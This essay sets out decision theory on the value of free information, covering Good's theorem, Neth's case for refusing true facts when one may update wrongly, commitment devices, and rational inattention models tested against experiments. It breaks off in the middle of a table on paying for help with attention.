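# Why a bounded decision maker cannot simply ignore harmful true information

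## The claim that a listener can always ignore an unhelpful fact

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a person can expect their choice to be if they learn the information before choosing. A standard result is that this value is never negative for an ideally rational person if the information is free. Most people would reach the same conclusion without any theory. A lie can hurt a listener who believes it, but a true statement seems safe because the listener can ignore it if it doesn't help.

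It matters how far that reasoning holds for real people whenever one party (the sender) decides which facts another (the receiver) will hear. The sender might be a lawyer, an advertiser or an AI system that answers questions. If receivers can always ignore facts that don't help them, a truthful sender cannot do them foreseeable harm. Otherwise, a sender may leave them worse off without making a false statement.

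In *Rational Aversion to Information*, the philosopher Sven Neth illustrates the intuition with a charming stranger at a horse track who offers an opinion on the next race. The bettor can ignore the opinion if it is no use, so listening seems harmless.

The statistician Leonard Savage made this thought part of a formal theory. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) considers a person who must choose one act from several without knowing the true state of the world. The person assigns a probability to each state and a utility (a number for how much they value the result) to each act in each state, then picks the act with the highest expected utility. If the person makes an observation first, they can plan a different act for each thing they might observe, but they can also plan the same act throughout, so they keep every option they had before. Savage writes that "the person is free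 to ignore the observation", and he takes this obvious fact to be the theory's version of the commonplace that knowledge does no harm.

Textbooks repeat this claim. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the economist Martin Osborne, who writes that a person deciding alone cannot be worse off with more information because "if she wishes, she can ignore the information". Osborne limits the claim to one person because information can hurt a player in a game, as he shows with an example. Two players do not know which of two equally likely states they are in. Player 2 has one safe option and two risky ones, and each risky option is better than the safe one in one state and yields nothing in the other. While both players are ignorant, player 2 plays safe, player 1 chooses the reply that suits this, and each gets 2. Suppose player 2 then learns the state and player 1 knows that she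 has. She will now take whichever risky option is better in that state. Player 1 expects this and protects himself, and she ends up with at most 1.5. Ignoring what she knows would help her only if player 1 could count on her doing so. The harm comes from player 1's reaction, and in Osborne's view someone who decides alone cannot be harmed this way.

### Good's theorem

The best-known proof is a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 to answer a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. One probability that a horse will win is based on the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another is based on that fact and many others. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the second, since each is correct relative to its evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the question back to John Maynard Keynes and earlier, and shows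 that Frank Ramsey, in an unpublished note, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in 1931, and Savage had all reached Good's kind of answer before him.

Good's result is about signals, which are observations whose probability depends on the true state of the world. It also relies on conditionalization, the rule that a person's new beliefs should equal their old beliefs conditional on what they have learned. If a bettor thinks a horse would have a three in four chance of winning in the rain, and then learns only that it will rain, they should give the horse a three in four chance.

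Neth's example has two horses, A and B, that are equally likely to win. A bet on either wins $1 if that horse wins and loses $2 if it does not, so it is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −$0.50 on average. The bettor can also stay out, which is worth $0 and is the best choice. But the bettor can first hear an accurate weather report for free. Rain and sunshine are equally likely, horse A has a ¾ chance of winning in the rain, and horse B has a ¾ chance in the sun. After a forecast of rain, the bettor bets on A and expects ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = $0.25. After a forecast of sun, they bet on B and expect the same. Hearing the report first is therefore worth $0.25 on average, compared with $0 for choosing without it.

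The general statement needs a little notation. Let e stand for each thing the person might learn, p(e) for its probability, f for each available act, and EU for expected utility. Then:

Σₑ p(e) · max_f EU(f | e) ≥ max_f EU(f)

The right-hand side is the best a person can do by choosing now. The left-hand side is the average, over everything they might learn, of the best they can do after learning it. The left-hand side can never be smaller. Suppose the person performs the act that is best now no matter what they learn. The expected utility of this plan, averaged over all the possible findings, is the act's original expected utility, which equals the right-hand side. On the left-hand side, the person chooses again after each finding, and the new choice is always at least as good as keeping to the original act. Torsell's presentation of the proof relies on one short lemma, that a sum of maxima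 is never less than the maximum of the sums. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the person learns.

### Where ignoring enters the proof

In the mathematics, ignoring a fact means following the stubborn plan, as an example from Savage shows. A shopper can buy zero, one, two or three pounds of grapes, which may be poor, fair or excellent. Going by looks alone, the best choice is one pound, worth 1 unit of utility. The grocer then offers a taste, which can leave any of five impressions, from worst to best. A plan assigns an amount to each impression, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans. One of them, the stubborn plan, is to buy a pound whatever the impression. The table compares that plan with the best one. Each entry is one impression's contribution to expected utility, in units of 1/128.

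| Impression from the taste | Buy one pound regardless | Best purchase | Value of best purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | −7 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | one pound | 11 |
| 3 | 32 | one pound | 32 |
| 4 | 43 | two pounds | 44 |
| 5 (best) | 49 | three pounds | 74 |
| Total | 128 | | 161 |

Buying a pound whatever the taste gives an expected payoff of 128/128, or 1, the same as the shopper could expect without tasting. The shopper does better by departing from this constant plan after three of the five impressions, so tasting adds 33/128, or about 0.26. The expected payoff cannot fall below 1 because the constant plan is always available and has no penalty. If constant plans were removed or penalized, the general guarantee would no longer hold.

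Ignoring is also the extreme case of garbling, which means making a new signal from an existing one by discarding detail or adding noise. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) summarizes David Blackwell's theorem that garbling an observation cannot raise the expected utility of a person who updates correctly and plays only against nature. Accordingly, the grape problem is worth 2 units to a shopper who can see the quality directly, 1.26 to one who gets only a blurred view of it by tasting, and 1 to one who cannot taste. The same paper warns that the intuition may not hold when there are several players or the reasoning is less than fully rational.

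Good's result that it is worth taking further evidence into account assumes that the cost of "collecting and using this evidence" is negligible. That cost includes the effort of getting a fact and working out its consequences, but not the effort of ignoring the fact once it is known.

Ayer's puzzle was about evidence a person already has. Good replied that such evidence can be thought of as a kind of record, so that consulting it is itself an observation, which one may make or skip. Graves (1989) separates the question of whether to use information one already has from the question of whether to acquire information one could get later. If people could always choose whether to consult their memories, much the same reasoning would answer both questions. But people recall things without deciding to, and someone who could easily have declined to hear a fact may be unable to keep it out of their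 thinking afterward.

The proof also assumes that the person has the same acts available before and after learning, values the outcomes the same way both times, and is certain that they will conditionalize. Neth rejects this last assumption even for rational people.

### True facts that leave a person worse off

Nobody disputes that learning a true fact can turn out badly. In the horse race, the favored horse still loses one time in four. A bettor who trusted the weather report then loses $2, while one who never heard it would not have bet. Neth counts this as bad luck. Good claims only that learning cannot make a person "foreseeably worse off", meaning worse off on average over everything that might happen, as judged beforehand.

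So an example of real harm must show up in that average. Suppose the weather report is less informative, so that the favored horse is only 60 percent likely to win. A bet is now worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −$0.20. At these stakes a horse needs at least a two in three chance of winning to be worth backing, so an ideal bettor hears the report and still stays out. A bettor who reads too much into the report, and treats 60 percent as 75, will bet every time and lose 20 cents a race on average. This bettor would do better without the reports, even though each one is true and relevant to the race.

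Facts like this are harmful true information, meaning accurate information that, on a fair forecast made in advance, will lead a given person to decide worse than they would without it. Whether information is harmful depends on the person, and the same report is harmless to the ideal bettor. The people at risk are bounded decision makers, which everyone is to some degree. They have limited attention, memory and computing power and do not always update their beliefs correctly.

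The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) describes a broader category in *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or help someone cause it. Much of the harm he discusses falls on third parties, as when someone publishes the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. One type, the biasing hazard, affects the person who learns the fact, because the information may trigger or strengthen a bias they already have and so lead them further from the truth.

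Bostrom's example is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to estimate the number of countries in Africa after a wheel of fortune had spun. Those who saw a higher number on the wheel tended to give higher estimates. The number was a true fact about the wheel and plainly had nothing to do with Africa, yet on Bostrom's reading it made the estimates less accurate. Researchers already guard against this sort of harm through blinding, which keeps information from a judge or examiner so that they never have to ignore it. Double-blind drug trials, for example, would serve little purpose if doctors and patients could disregard at will who had received the drug. Bostrom aimed to catalog such hazards, and he does not try to say how common or serious they are.

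### What ignoring a fact requires

Ignoring is easy for a shopper who settled on one pound of grapes before tasting any. They can write the amount down and stick to it. It is much harder for someone who learns the fact first and has to form the judgment afterward, because there is no earlier decision to go back to and they must work out what they would have thought. A person in that position needs several things at once:

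- Their attention must not go to the fact against their will. Bostrom's example is an advertising jingle that loops in the mind when one would rather think about something else. Someone who cannot stop dwelling on a fact pays for it in time and concentration, even if they never believe it is relevant.
- They must recognize the fact as one to discount. This is awkward, because people usually have to take a fact in before they can tell that it is no use. The bettor who overread the weather report would have been quite willing to ignore a useless forecast, but thought this one was worth acting on.
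- They must be able to judge as if they did not know it. Recognizing a fact as irrelevant does not achieve this by itself, as the wheel of fortune suggests.
- They must control what they process in the first place. Bostrom describes defense lawyers who answer a demand for incriminating documents with such a mass of archive material that the prosecution cannot find the relevant pages in time for the trial. The prosecutors may ignore any useless page they like, but only after looking at it.

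Economic models usually assume that a person can discard a piece of information at no cost and decide as if they had never received it. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006) call this assumption "free disposal" or "reversibility" in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*. They observe that nearly all economic discussion of information assumes that having more of it never makes decisions worse, partly because economists suppose that people can ignore information that has no value. They doubt this, because people cannot always return to their earlier state of mind after learning something, even when doing so would benefit them. They base this doubt on experiments about the curse of knowledge, the inability to judge as one would have without a fact one now knows.

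Even some critics of Good's conclusion do not question free disposal, the assumption that a person can ignore information. *When Ignorance is Bliss* argues that a person is sometimes better off ignoring information if they represent uncertainty with a set of probability measures instead of a single one. This is an exception to the rule that more information is better, but the remedy works only for someone who can ignore the information.

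A defender of the theorem can reply that a fact the listener cannot ignore is not free, and Good's result applies only to free information. Wheeler describes it as part of Bayesian lore that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. Savage gave a similar reply about a sick person who would rather not find out whether the illness is mortal. He suggested that information that seems free may not be, because it can do psychological harm. He admitted that this interpretation might seem forced, and referred back to his earlier warning that too much reinterpretation of this kind can reduce a theory to a tautology.

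That warning also applies to failures to ignore a fact. A theorist can count these failures as losses, and the inequality still holds. But it then applies only to people who can ignore a fact without loss, and algebra can't establish whether a particular listener is one of them. The listener may not know either. Loewenstein and colleagues found that many people do not realize when accurate information will hurt them, and some will even pay to get it.

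## Decision theory for a person who may fail to ignore what they learn

Some people can foresee that a fact will mislead them. A teacher who covers the names on essays knows that the names should not affect the grades, but suspects that they would. Neth argues that expected utility theory, the theory behind Good's theorem, can require such a person to turn down free information, even when it is relevant to their decision.

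### Being certain of one's own updating

Good's proof assumes that people conditionalize on whatever they learn and then choose accordingly. Someone who relies on the proof to decide whether to listen must therefore expect to do so. They must give probability 1 to conditionalizing, a condition Neth calls Immodesty. Actually conditionalizing is not enough without that certainty. Neth's alternative is Modesty, which means giving some positive probability to failing to conditionalize.

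Good's proof applies only if a person is certain that they will conditionalize on what they learn. It does not cover someone who doubts this, even if they have never misjudged a piece of evidence and never will. If someone is certain but wrong, the proof still implies that they should listen, and they may end up worse off.

Neth argues that a rational person should be modest, giving some probability to the possibility that they will fail to conditionalize. To say that someone will conditionalize is to make a prediction about their mind, and Ramsey had already remarked that learning one thing might, for psychological reasons, change a person's whole system of beliefs. A stroke could have that effect, as could an ordinary mistake such as forgetting how rare a disease is when a test comes back positive. A person who gives failure a probability of zero can also never raise it by conditionalizing.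 Oddly, even if they learned that they had just swallowed a drug that makes people misjudge coin flips, they would remain certain of judging the next coin flip correctly.

Neth can agree that rationality requires conditionalizing, because a person may plan to do so and still doubt that they will manage it, just as a runner may plan to finish a ten-kilometer race and doubt that they will. Some Bayesians hold that rationality puts no limits on starting beliefs beyond the axioms of probability. Neth's arguments won't persuade them, but they have no grounds for insisting on Immodesty either, since the axioms don't imply it.

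### Ann's coin flips

In Neth's example, Ann knows that someone will flip a fair coin twice. She can bet on heads or tails for the second flip, winning $1 if right and losing $2 if wrong, or play safe and get $0. She can also look at the first flip before choosing. The flips are independent, so if she conditionalizes she will play safe whatever she sees.

Ann gives a small probability ε to committing the gambler's fallacy. In that case, after seeing heads she would become 90 percent confident that the next flip will be tails, and after seeing tails she would expect heads. By her new beliefs the bet would be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70, so she would take it. By her present beliefs it is worth −$0.50. The value of looking is therefore

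ε × (−0.50) + (1 − ε) × 0 = −ε/2

which is below zero for any positive ε. Ann does better not to look.

The first flip could never have helped Ann, so she loses nothing by refusing to see it. Neth therefore adds a case in which the evidence is relevant. The coin now has an unknown bias, and after one head Ann should give the next head a probability of ⅔. She can make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or a large one that wins $2 or loses $10. Before the first flip, no option is worth more than $0. After a head, the small bet on heads is worth $0.33 and the large one is worth −$2. But with probability ε, Ann overreacts to the flip, becomes 90 percent confident of heads and takes the large bet. (At exactly 90 percent the two bets tie at $0.80, so she must be slightly more confident than Neth supposes.) Looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative once ε exceeds 1/7.

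Ann might never make either mistake, since Neth stipulates that she may conditionalize every time in the actual world. She refuses the information because she predicts her own later choices and takes into account the risk of a bad one.

### The horse race with a fallible listener

The same method works for the earlier horse race, where a bet wins $1 or loses $2.

*Illustration 1.* A stable hand mentions, truthfully, that horse A has the same name as last year's champion. The remark does not change either horse's chances. With probability q, the listener fails to ignore it and bets on A, for an expected loss of $0.50. Otherwise they do not bet. Hearing the remark therefore has an expected value of −$0.50q, which is a loss of 10 cents if q is 0.2.

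*Illustration 2: a useful report, misused.* The weather report gives one horse a ¾ chance. With probability 1 − q the listener backs that horse and expects $0.25. With probability q they muddle the report and back the other one, which is worth ¼ × 1 − ¾ × 2 = −$1.25. Hearing the report is worth

0.25(1 − q) − 1.25q = 0.25 − 1.5q

which is positive only if q is below 1/6. At one mistake in ten, the report is still worth 10 cents. At one in five, the listener should decline it.

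In each case the break-even probability of misuse is the gain from using the information well, divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from using it badly. For the weather report this is 0.25/(0.25 + 1.25). The irrelevant remark offers no gain, so any chance of misuse is a reason to refuse it. Information that is only slightly useful is worth accepting only if misuse is unlikely. If a losing bet cost $2.90 instead of $2, using the weather report well would gain 2.5 cents and misusing it would lose about $1.93, so the listener should accept it only if they expected to misuse it less than about 1.3 percent of the time.

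### A value of information that can be negative

Neth generalizes these calculations. Good's formula credits the person with the best act after each finding. Neth's uses the act they will actually choose, weighted by how likely they are to choose it. In the notation used for Good's theorem:

V = Σₑ p(e) · Σ_f p(choose f | e) · EU(f | e) − max_f EU(f)

The formula assumes that a person's mistakes are unrelated to which act is really best. That excludes, for example, someone who abandons conditionalization because they can foresee the next coin flip. If the person is certain of conditionalizing, V equals Good's value of information. Doubt about conditionalizing can lower V but never raise it.

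Neth also proves that for every modest person, however small their doubt, there is some decision before which they should refuse free information. The proof constructs a bet that the person would accept only by mistake. Suppose conditionalizing on a forecast of rain would put a horse's chance of winning at 60 percent, but the listener thinks there is a slight possibility that they will end up at 62 percent instead. They are offered a bet that wins $39 if the horse wins, loses $61 if it doesn't, and is void unless the forecast is rain. The bet is worth −$1 at 60 percent and +$1 at 62 percent, so they will accept it only if they update incorrectly.

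The theorem does not imply that modest people should usually refuse. A listener who misuses one weather report in ten should still hear it before an ordinary race. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes a condition called Total Trust, which Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved holds exactly when a person prefers to learn first, whatever the decision. Roughly, a person told only that their later self will value a bet at some amount or more must then value it at least that much. The weather report example violates this condition for any positive q, because a later self who backs a horse values the bet at $0.25, while the present self, told only that the later self will back that horse, values it at 0.25 − 1.5q dollars.

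Some errors in updating are safer than others. Whitmeyer's *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) compares people who overreact, moving further from their old beliefs than conditionalization allows, with people who underreact. In his example, an act pays 20 in a good state and −30 in an equally likely bad state, and doing nothing pays 0. The act is worth taking only if the good state has a probability above 3/5. A signal either rules out the good state or raises its probability to 9/16, so a person who conditionalizes does nothing either way. An overreactor who treats 9/16 as 5/8 will act, at an expected loss of 1.875. The probability of getting this result is 8/9, so the signal lowers the overreactor's expected payoff by about 1.67.

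An underreactor whose beliefs move only halfway to where they should may miss a good opportunity, but information can never leave them worse off than no information, a result that Whitmeyer credits to Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023). A more detailed signal can still be worse for them than a less detailed one. For example, a signal that puts the probability of the good state at either 0 or 3/4 earns them 5 on average. Splitting the 3/4 into 5/8 and 7/8 reduces this to about 4.58, because they fail to act at 5/8. By contrast, someone who gives facts too much weight can lose money they would have kept by hearing nothing.

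All these losses arise from judging the later choice by the beliefs the person would hold if they had updated soundly from their earlier ones. A listener who has mixed up which horse likes rain expects to make $0.25 on the wrong horse, just as a careful listener expects to make $0.25 on the right one. If we value each choice as the person does when making it, the report is worth $0.25 whatever q is. Whitmeyer notes that by this measure, some information is always at least as good as none. Pettigrew rejects the measure and gives an example in which true evidence always makes the losing bet look profitable. The person knows beforehand that learning will lower their utility by 6 units, and it would be strange to call that a gain because they will feel optimistic when they place the bet.

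### Whether the harm is only a hidden cost

A defender of Good can give the hidden-cost reply that Wheeler describes and say that the remark and the weather report were not free.

Good's value minus Neth's can always be treated as a cost of the information. This cost is 0.5q for the irrelevant remark and 1.5q for the weather report. Neth's result that doubt never raises the value of information guarantees that the cost is never negative, provided that mistakes are unrelated to which act is best. But calculating the cost requires first predicting what the listener will choose, which is the calculation Neth recommends. Both methods then advise the listener to refuse the weather report when q is above 1/6.

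The expected loss from learning is unlike the price of a library ticket or the effort of reading. It grows a hundredfold when the stakes do, even if the report is no longer or harder to follow, and it disappears if the listener has no bet to place. The information in Neth's examples counts as free by Good's standard, since it changes only the person's beliefs. Real messages also take time and effort, which can be subtracted separately. A shorter report would take less of both, but it would not help a listener who draws the wrong conclusion from it.

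### Whether refusing evidence is irrational

Another objection is that a theory which tells people to avoid evidence must be mistaken. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld (2008), whom Neth quotes, ask whether a theory of rational choice should ever require or permit "paying not to see cost-free data". If not, they write, the only acceptable theory they know of is Bayesian decision theory with a single, well-behaved probability distribution. Several writers have rejected rivals to expected utility theory because those theories can lead people to refuse free data.

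Ann, an expected utility maximizer with a single probability distribution, also fails the test. If someone is about to show her the first flip of the fair coin, she should be willing to pay up to ε/2 to prevent it. A listener who expects to misuse half of all weather reports should be willing to pay up to 50 cents not to hear one. So if failing the test discredits a theory, it discredits expected utility theory once that theory allows people to doubt their own updating.

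The test can survive in a narrower form. One can apply it only to people who are certain of conditionalizing, in which case expected utility theory passes, while a theory that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can still fail. That is a fair reason to prefer one theory to another, but it gives no reason to look to a person who isn't certain. (Games and imprecise probabilities produce further exceptions to Good's conclusion, but these do not depend on any failure to ignore a fact.)

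Neth also gives everyday examples in which refusing information seems sensible. A patient might decline a blood test because a slight rise in a marker within the normal range would look like a trend and lead to needless further tests. An investor might avoid checking a portfolio daily for fear of reacting to noise. A person might stop talking to a manipulator who says only true things. Each refusal has other possible explanations, such as the wish to avoid bad news, and Neth grants that he has no conclusive argument for his own explanation. Still, the examples show that people can refuse free information without being confused about its value.

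### Binding oneself to the original choice

The most serious reply is that a rational person need not refuse information, because they could listen and then stick to the choice they would have made without it. This is the stubborn plan from Good's proof. If the listener can bind themselves to it, Good's guarantee holds however badly they update.

Neth's argument assumes that a person cannot simply ignore what they have learned. After the flip, Ann chooses by whatever beliefs she then has, and her options don't include acts such as adopting a particular set of beliefs after learning. Neth acknowledges that if they did, one could argue that anyone certain they will maximize expected utility is also certain they will conditionalize, though uncertainty about updating complicates that argument. Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about whether a person should decide by what they could do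 later or by what they will do. The two sides give opposite advice to a listener who could use the report well but probably won't.

Neth compares Ann to Odysseus, and the story contains two remedies. The sailors stop their ears with wax and do not hear the Sirens. Odysseus hears them, because he has had the crew tie him to the mast. In the horse race, these remedies have different values:

| Arrangement | Expected value | If q = 0.1 | If q = 0.5 |
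|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the weather report | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Hear it and decide afterward | 0.25 − 1.5q | $0.10 | −$0.50 |
| Hear it, bound to stay out | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Hear it, bound to back the favored horse | 0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Committing in advance to the best response to each forecast is better than refusing the report. With q at 0.5, a listener should pay up to 25 cents for a way to commit. With q at 0.1, they should pay up to 15 cents, because deciding afterward is already worth 10. Committing is no better than refusing the irrelevant remark, because there is nothing to gain from hearing it. Whitmeyer cites a similar result by Li and Zhou (2016) that, for almost all people who dislike not knowing the odds, more information is never worse if they can commit to their actions in advance.

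Commitment is therefore needed only by a person who is unsure they will conditionalize, since the later self of someone who is certain will agree with the plan. The unsure person needs a commitment that holds even when their later self disagrees. A listener who has muddled the forecast expects to lose $1.25 on the planned horse and gain $0.25 on the other, so keeping to the plan seems to cost them $1.50. A written reminder to themselves won't always be enough to make them keep to it. If they misuse half of all reports without a resolution, having one makes the report worth hearing only if they keep it more than two-thirds of the time.

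Some people can have someone else carry out their plan. A bookmaker might accept a single bet now, on horse A if it rains and on horse B if the sun shines. That bet is worth $0.25, and the bettor never has to hear the forecast. Pettigrew argues more generally that evidence has no value to someone who can already choose from a rich enough range of such conditional options. But to make such a plan, a person must know in advance how to respond to each possible finding. A teacher cannot commit to a grade for an essay she has not read, so she has to cover the student's name if she doubts that she can disregard it.

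## Models in which the receiver chooses what to process

A teacher who covers the names on her students' essays keeps the names from reaching her and affecting the grades. Economists study such choices about what to process with rational inattention models, in which a person weighs better decisions against the attention they require. People in these models have limited attention, yet extra information never leaves them worse off, because they fully control what they take in.

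### A price on attention

The economist Christopher Sims began this line of work to explain why prices and spending react slowly to news. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) assumes that what a person observes can affect their actions only through a communication channel with finite capacity. An investor may therefore have every market price on a screen and still act on a rough impression of them.

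Sims capped the amount of information a person could process. Most later models instead subtract a constant amount from the person's payoff for each unit processed, so people process more when more is at stake. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) treat this version as the benchmark in *Rational Inattention*. The receiver first chooses a signal about the true state, as precise or imprecise as they like. They then observe the signal, conditionalize on it and take the act with the highest expected payoff.

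The unit of processing comes from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a person is. If they give the possible states probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This is zero for someone who is sure of the state. With two states it is highest when they are equally likely, at ln 2, or about 0.693. The unit is the nat, and 0.693 nats make one bit, which is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The mutual information between a signal and the state is the entropy before the signal minus the average entropy after it:

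I = H(before) − average H(after)

Attention then costs λI, where λ is the cost per nat. A signal that never changes the receiver's beliefs has zero mutual information, so it costs nothing. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, motivate this measure by imagining a person who learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each. If the person asks the best possible questions, the expected total cost is proportional to the mutual information.

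### The choice formula

Matějka and McKay worked out how such a receiver will choose from a list of acts. If the true payoffs of the acts are v₁, v₂ and so on, the probability of choosing act i is

P(i | v) = pᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ pⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the receiver chooses act i, averaged over all the states. It is the receiver's starting tendency to choose that act, based on what they believed before looking. The formula multiplies each pᵢ by a factor that grows with the act's true payoff, then scales the results to add up to one. If processing information is difficult, the factors are all close to one and the choice depends mainly on prior beliefs, but if it is easy, the receiver almost always finds the best act. The pᵢ are part of the receiver's optimal plan, so they change with the payoffs, the prior beliefs and λ.

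If nothing distinguishes the acts in advance, the pᵢ are equal and cancel out, leaving the logit formula, which economists had long used to describe choices with random errors. Engh (2026) has since derived the main results in a different way and extended them to arbitrary sets of acts.

Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the receiver gets 1 for an act that matches the state and 0 otherwise. Each nat of information they process reduces their payoff by 0.5. The factor is e^(1/0.5) = e², or 7.39, for the right act and e⁰ = 1 for the wrong one, so the receiver is right with probability 7.39/8.39, or about 88 percent. Their uncertainty falls from 0.693 nats to 0.365, so they process 0.328 nats, which reduces their payoff by 0.16. Their expected payoff is therefore 0.88 − 0.16 = 0.72, compared with 0.5 if they guess without processing anything. The table shows why they don't process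 more.

| Chance of being right | Nats processed | Attention cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 0.041 | 0.659 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.096 | 0.704 |
| 88% | 0.328 | 0.164 | 0.717 |
| 95% | 0.495 | 0.247 | 0.703 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.653 |

Each extra point of accuracy takes more processing than the one before, and beyond 88 percent the gain no longer justifies the extra processing. If the prize were 2 instead of 1, the receiver would process more information and be right 98 percent of the time.

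If one state has a probability of ¾ and the prize is again 1, the receiver is still right 88 percent of the time, but they process less information and choose the act that suits the likelier state about 83 percent of the time. When the unlikely state is true, they choose wrongly about two times in five. Once the likelier state has a probability above 88 percent, they stop looking and act on it. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an employer who does the same, accepting or rejecting an applicant unseen because prior beliefs about the applicant are strong enough. Such people ignore information that would improve their decisions, and doing so takes no effort.

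### Why more information cannot hurt this receiver

Someone else often determines what information is available. In *Optimal Attention Management*, by Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), a sender makes a signal available and the receiver may process that signal or any garbling of it. Suppose the sender then offers a more detailed signal. Any garbling of the old signal is also a garbling of the new one, so the receiver can still choose exactly what they chose before, at the same cost. With W(S) for the best net payoff available from a signal S,

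W(S) = max over garblings g of S of [expected payoff from g − λI(g)]

and W cannot fall when S becomes more detailed, because the maximum then covers a larger set. A receiver who is offered a perfect report in the two-state example chooses a blurred version that is right 88 percent of the time. If the sender adds a hundred irrelevant facts, the receiver chooses the same blurred version and still nets 0.72.

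The argument has the same form as Good's proof, except that the receiver keeps the same signal instead of the same act. The choice set again includes free disposal by assumption, so the result cannot show that people have it.

The horse race shows how much this assumption matters. A listener who uses the weather report correctly expects to gain 25 cents from it. If attention costs λ dollars per nat, the choice formula implies that the listener ignores the forecast and stays out whenever λ is above about 37 cents. At 20 cents per nat, they follow the forecast closely and expect to net about 11 cents. Unlike the earlier listener who muddled the forecasts, they never expect less than the $0 they would get without a report.

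The guarantee covers the receiver's payoff after subtracting the cost of attention. The decision itself can still get worse when there is more to read, which can give even a well-meaning sender a reason to withhold information.

### What the receiver no longer has to do

Rational inattention models assume two of the four things that ignoring a fact requires. The receiver controls what they process, and the fact does not draw their attention against their will. Matějka and McKay write that the decision maker is "completely free in choosing what questions to ask", and the receiver gets no answers to questions they did not ask. The model therefore leaves out involuntary thoughts, such as a jingle that runs through someone's head all day.

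The model also assumes that the receiver knows how every possible signal relates to the payoffs, so they can rule out a useless fact without inspecting it. A real reader usually has to look first, which can take much more effort. Suppose prosecutors know that one page in an archive of 1,000 is incriminating. Mutual information measures the effort of finding it as ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is about ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Doubling the archive adds only one question. Reading page by page would take about 500 pages on average, and doubling the archive would double that. Defense lawyers who flood the prosecution with documents are relying on the effort of reading page by page.

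In these models, the receiver never needs the ability to judge as if they did not know a fact. A fact they chose not to process does not affect their judgment, and they correctly use any fact they did process, so they never hold information that they would do better to set aside. Matějka and McKay prove that, under an optimal plan, no two signals lead to the same act, since telling them apart would be wasted effort.

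### Tests of whether people allocate attention optimally

Nobody can observe the cost of another person's attention directly. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) therefore gives a test of whether people's choices are consistent with optimal attention under some cost. First, a person must choose the best act given what they have learned, so that no switch from one act to another would improve their results. Second, they must allocate their attention well across problems, so that they could not earn more in total by swapping the information they gathered for one problem with what they gathered for another.

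Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, applied this test to students at New York University and Columbia. The students saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose between acts whose payoffs depended on how many were red. They had no time limit and could have counted the balls, but very few did.

In one experiment, students judged whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. They faced four versions of this problem 50 times each, and a correct answer added 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points to their probability of winning $40, depending on the version. The test here requires only that students choose an answer more often when it is correct, and that they do not become less accurate as the reward rises. Of the students, 81 percent showed no significant violation. Dean and Neligh themselves call the setting undemanding.

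The specific mutual-information cost did worse. It implies that the log odds of being right are proportional to the reward, so someone who is right 55 percent of the time for 5 points should be right about 98 percent of the time for 95. Students typically responded less strongly than that. Sims's fixed cap also failed, because it implies that people cannot process more when the reward rises.

Another experiment varied the number of red balls around 50 and gave the same prize for correctly judging which side of 50 the number was on, however far from 50 it was. Under a mutual information model, 51 should be as easy to tell from 50 as 60 is, because the payoffs are the same. The students found 60 easier.

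Other results favored the theory. When Dean and Neligh raised the prior probability of one state from 50 to 85 percent, they found little sign that students neglected the prior, as people do when they forget how rare a disease is. In another experiment, adding a new option made an existing one more popular. The new option gave students a reason to look closely, and some who did found that the existing option was best. This cannot happen in models where attention does not respond to incentives. Bhui and Jiao (2023), in *Attention Constraints and Learning in Categories*, also found support for the theory in five experiments that tracked mouse movements. Participants focused on category-level information, a simpler alternative to studying each item, in a way consistent with rational principles.

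These experiments show that people look harder when the reward for doing so is larger. They provide less evidence about harmful true information, because every ball on Dean and Neligh's screens was relevant to the answer. A student could learn too little from looking, but never had to keep a tempting, useless fact out of the decision.

### Whether people know their own attention

To choose well, the receiver must also know how much effort attention takes. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, tested this by asking how much people would pay for help with attention. In one experiment, 2,306 online workers could earn a bonus for completing a survey that would open days or weeks later, and stated how much they would pay for three reminder emails. In another, 1,465 participants judged whether an image contained more correct or incorrect sums, and could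 pay for an easier version.

The test relies on how this willingness to pay changes with the bonus. If reminders make someone 29 percentage points more likely to finish, each extra dollar of bonus makes the reminders worth 29 cents more to them. A fixed dislike of emails doesn't affect this increase, since it lowers willingness to pay by the same amount at every bonus. The table compares the predicted and observed increases.

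| Help on offer | Gain in success rate | Predicted increase per extra $1 | Observed increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders, bonus of $3 or $4 | 29 points | $0.29 | $0.07 |
| Reminders, bonus of $11 or $12 | 16 points | $0.16 | $0.02 |
| 10 sums instead of 100 | 19 points | $0.19 | $0.10 |
| A clearer majority of correct or incorrect sums | 26 points | $0.26 | −$0.01 |

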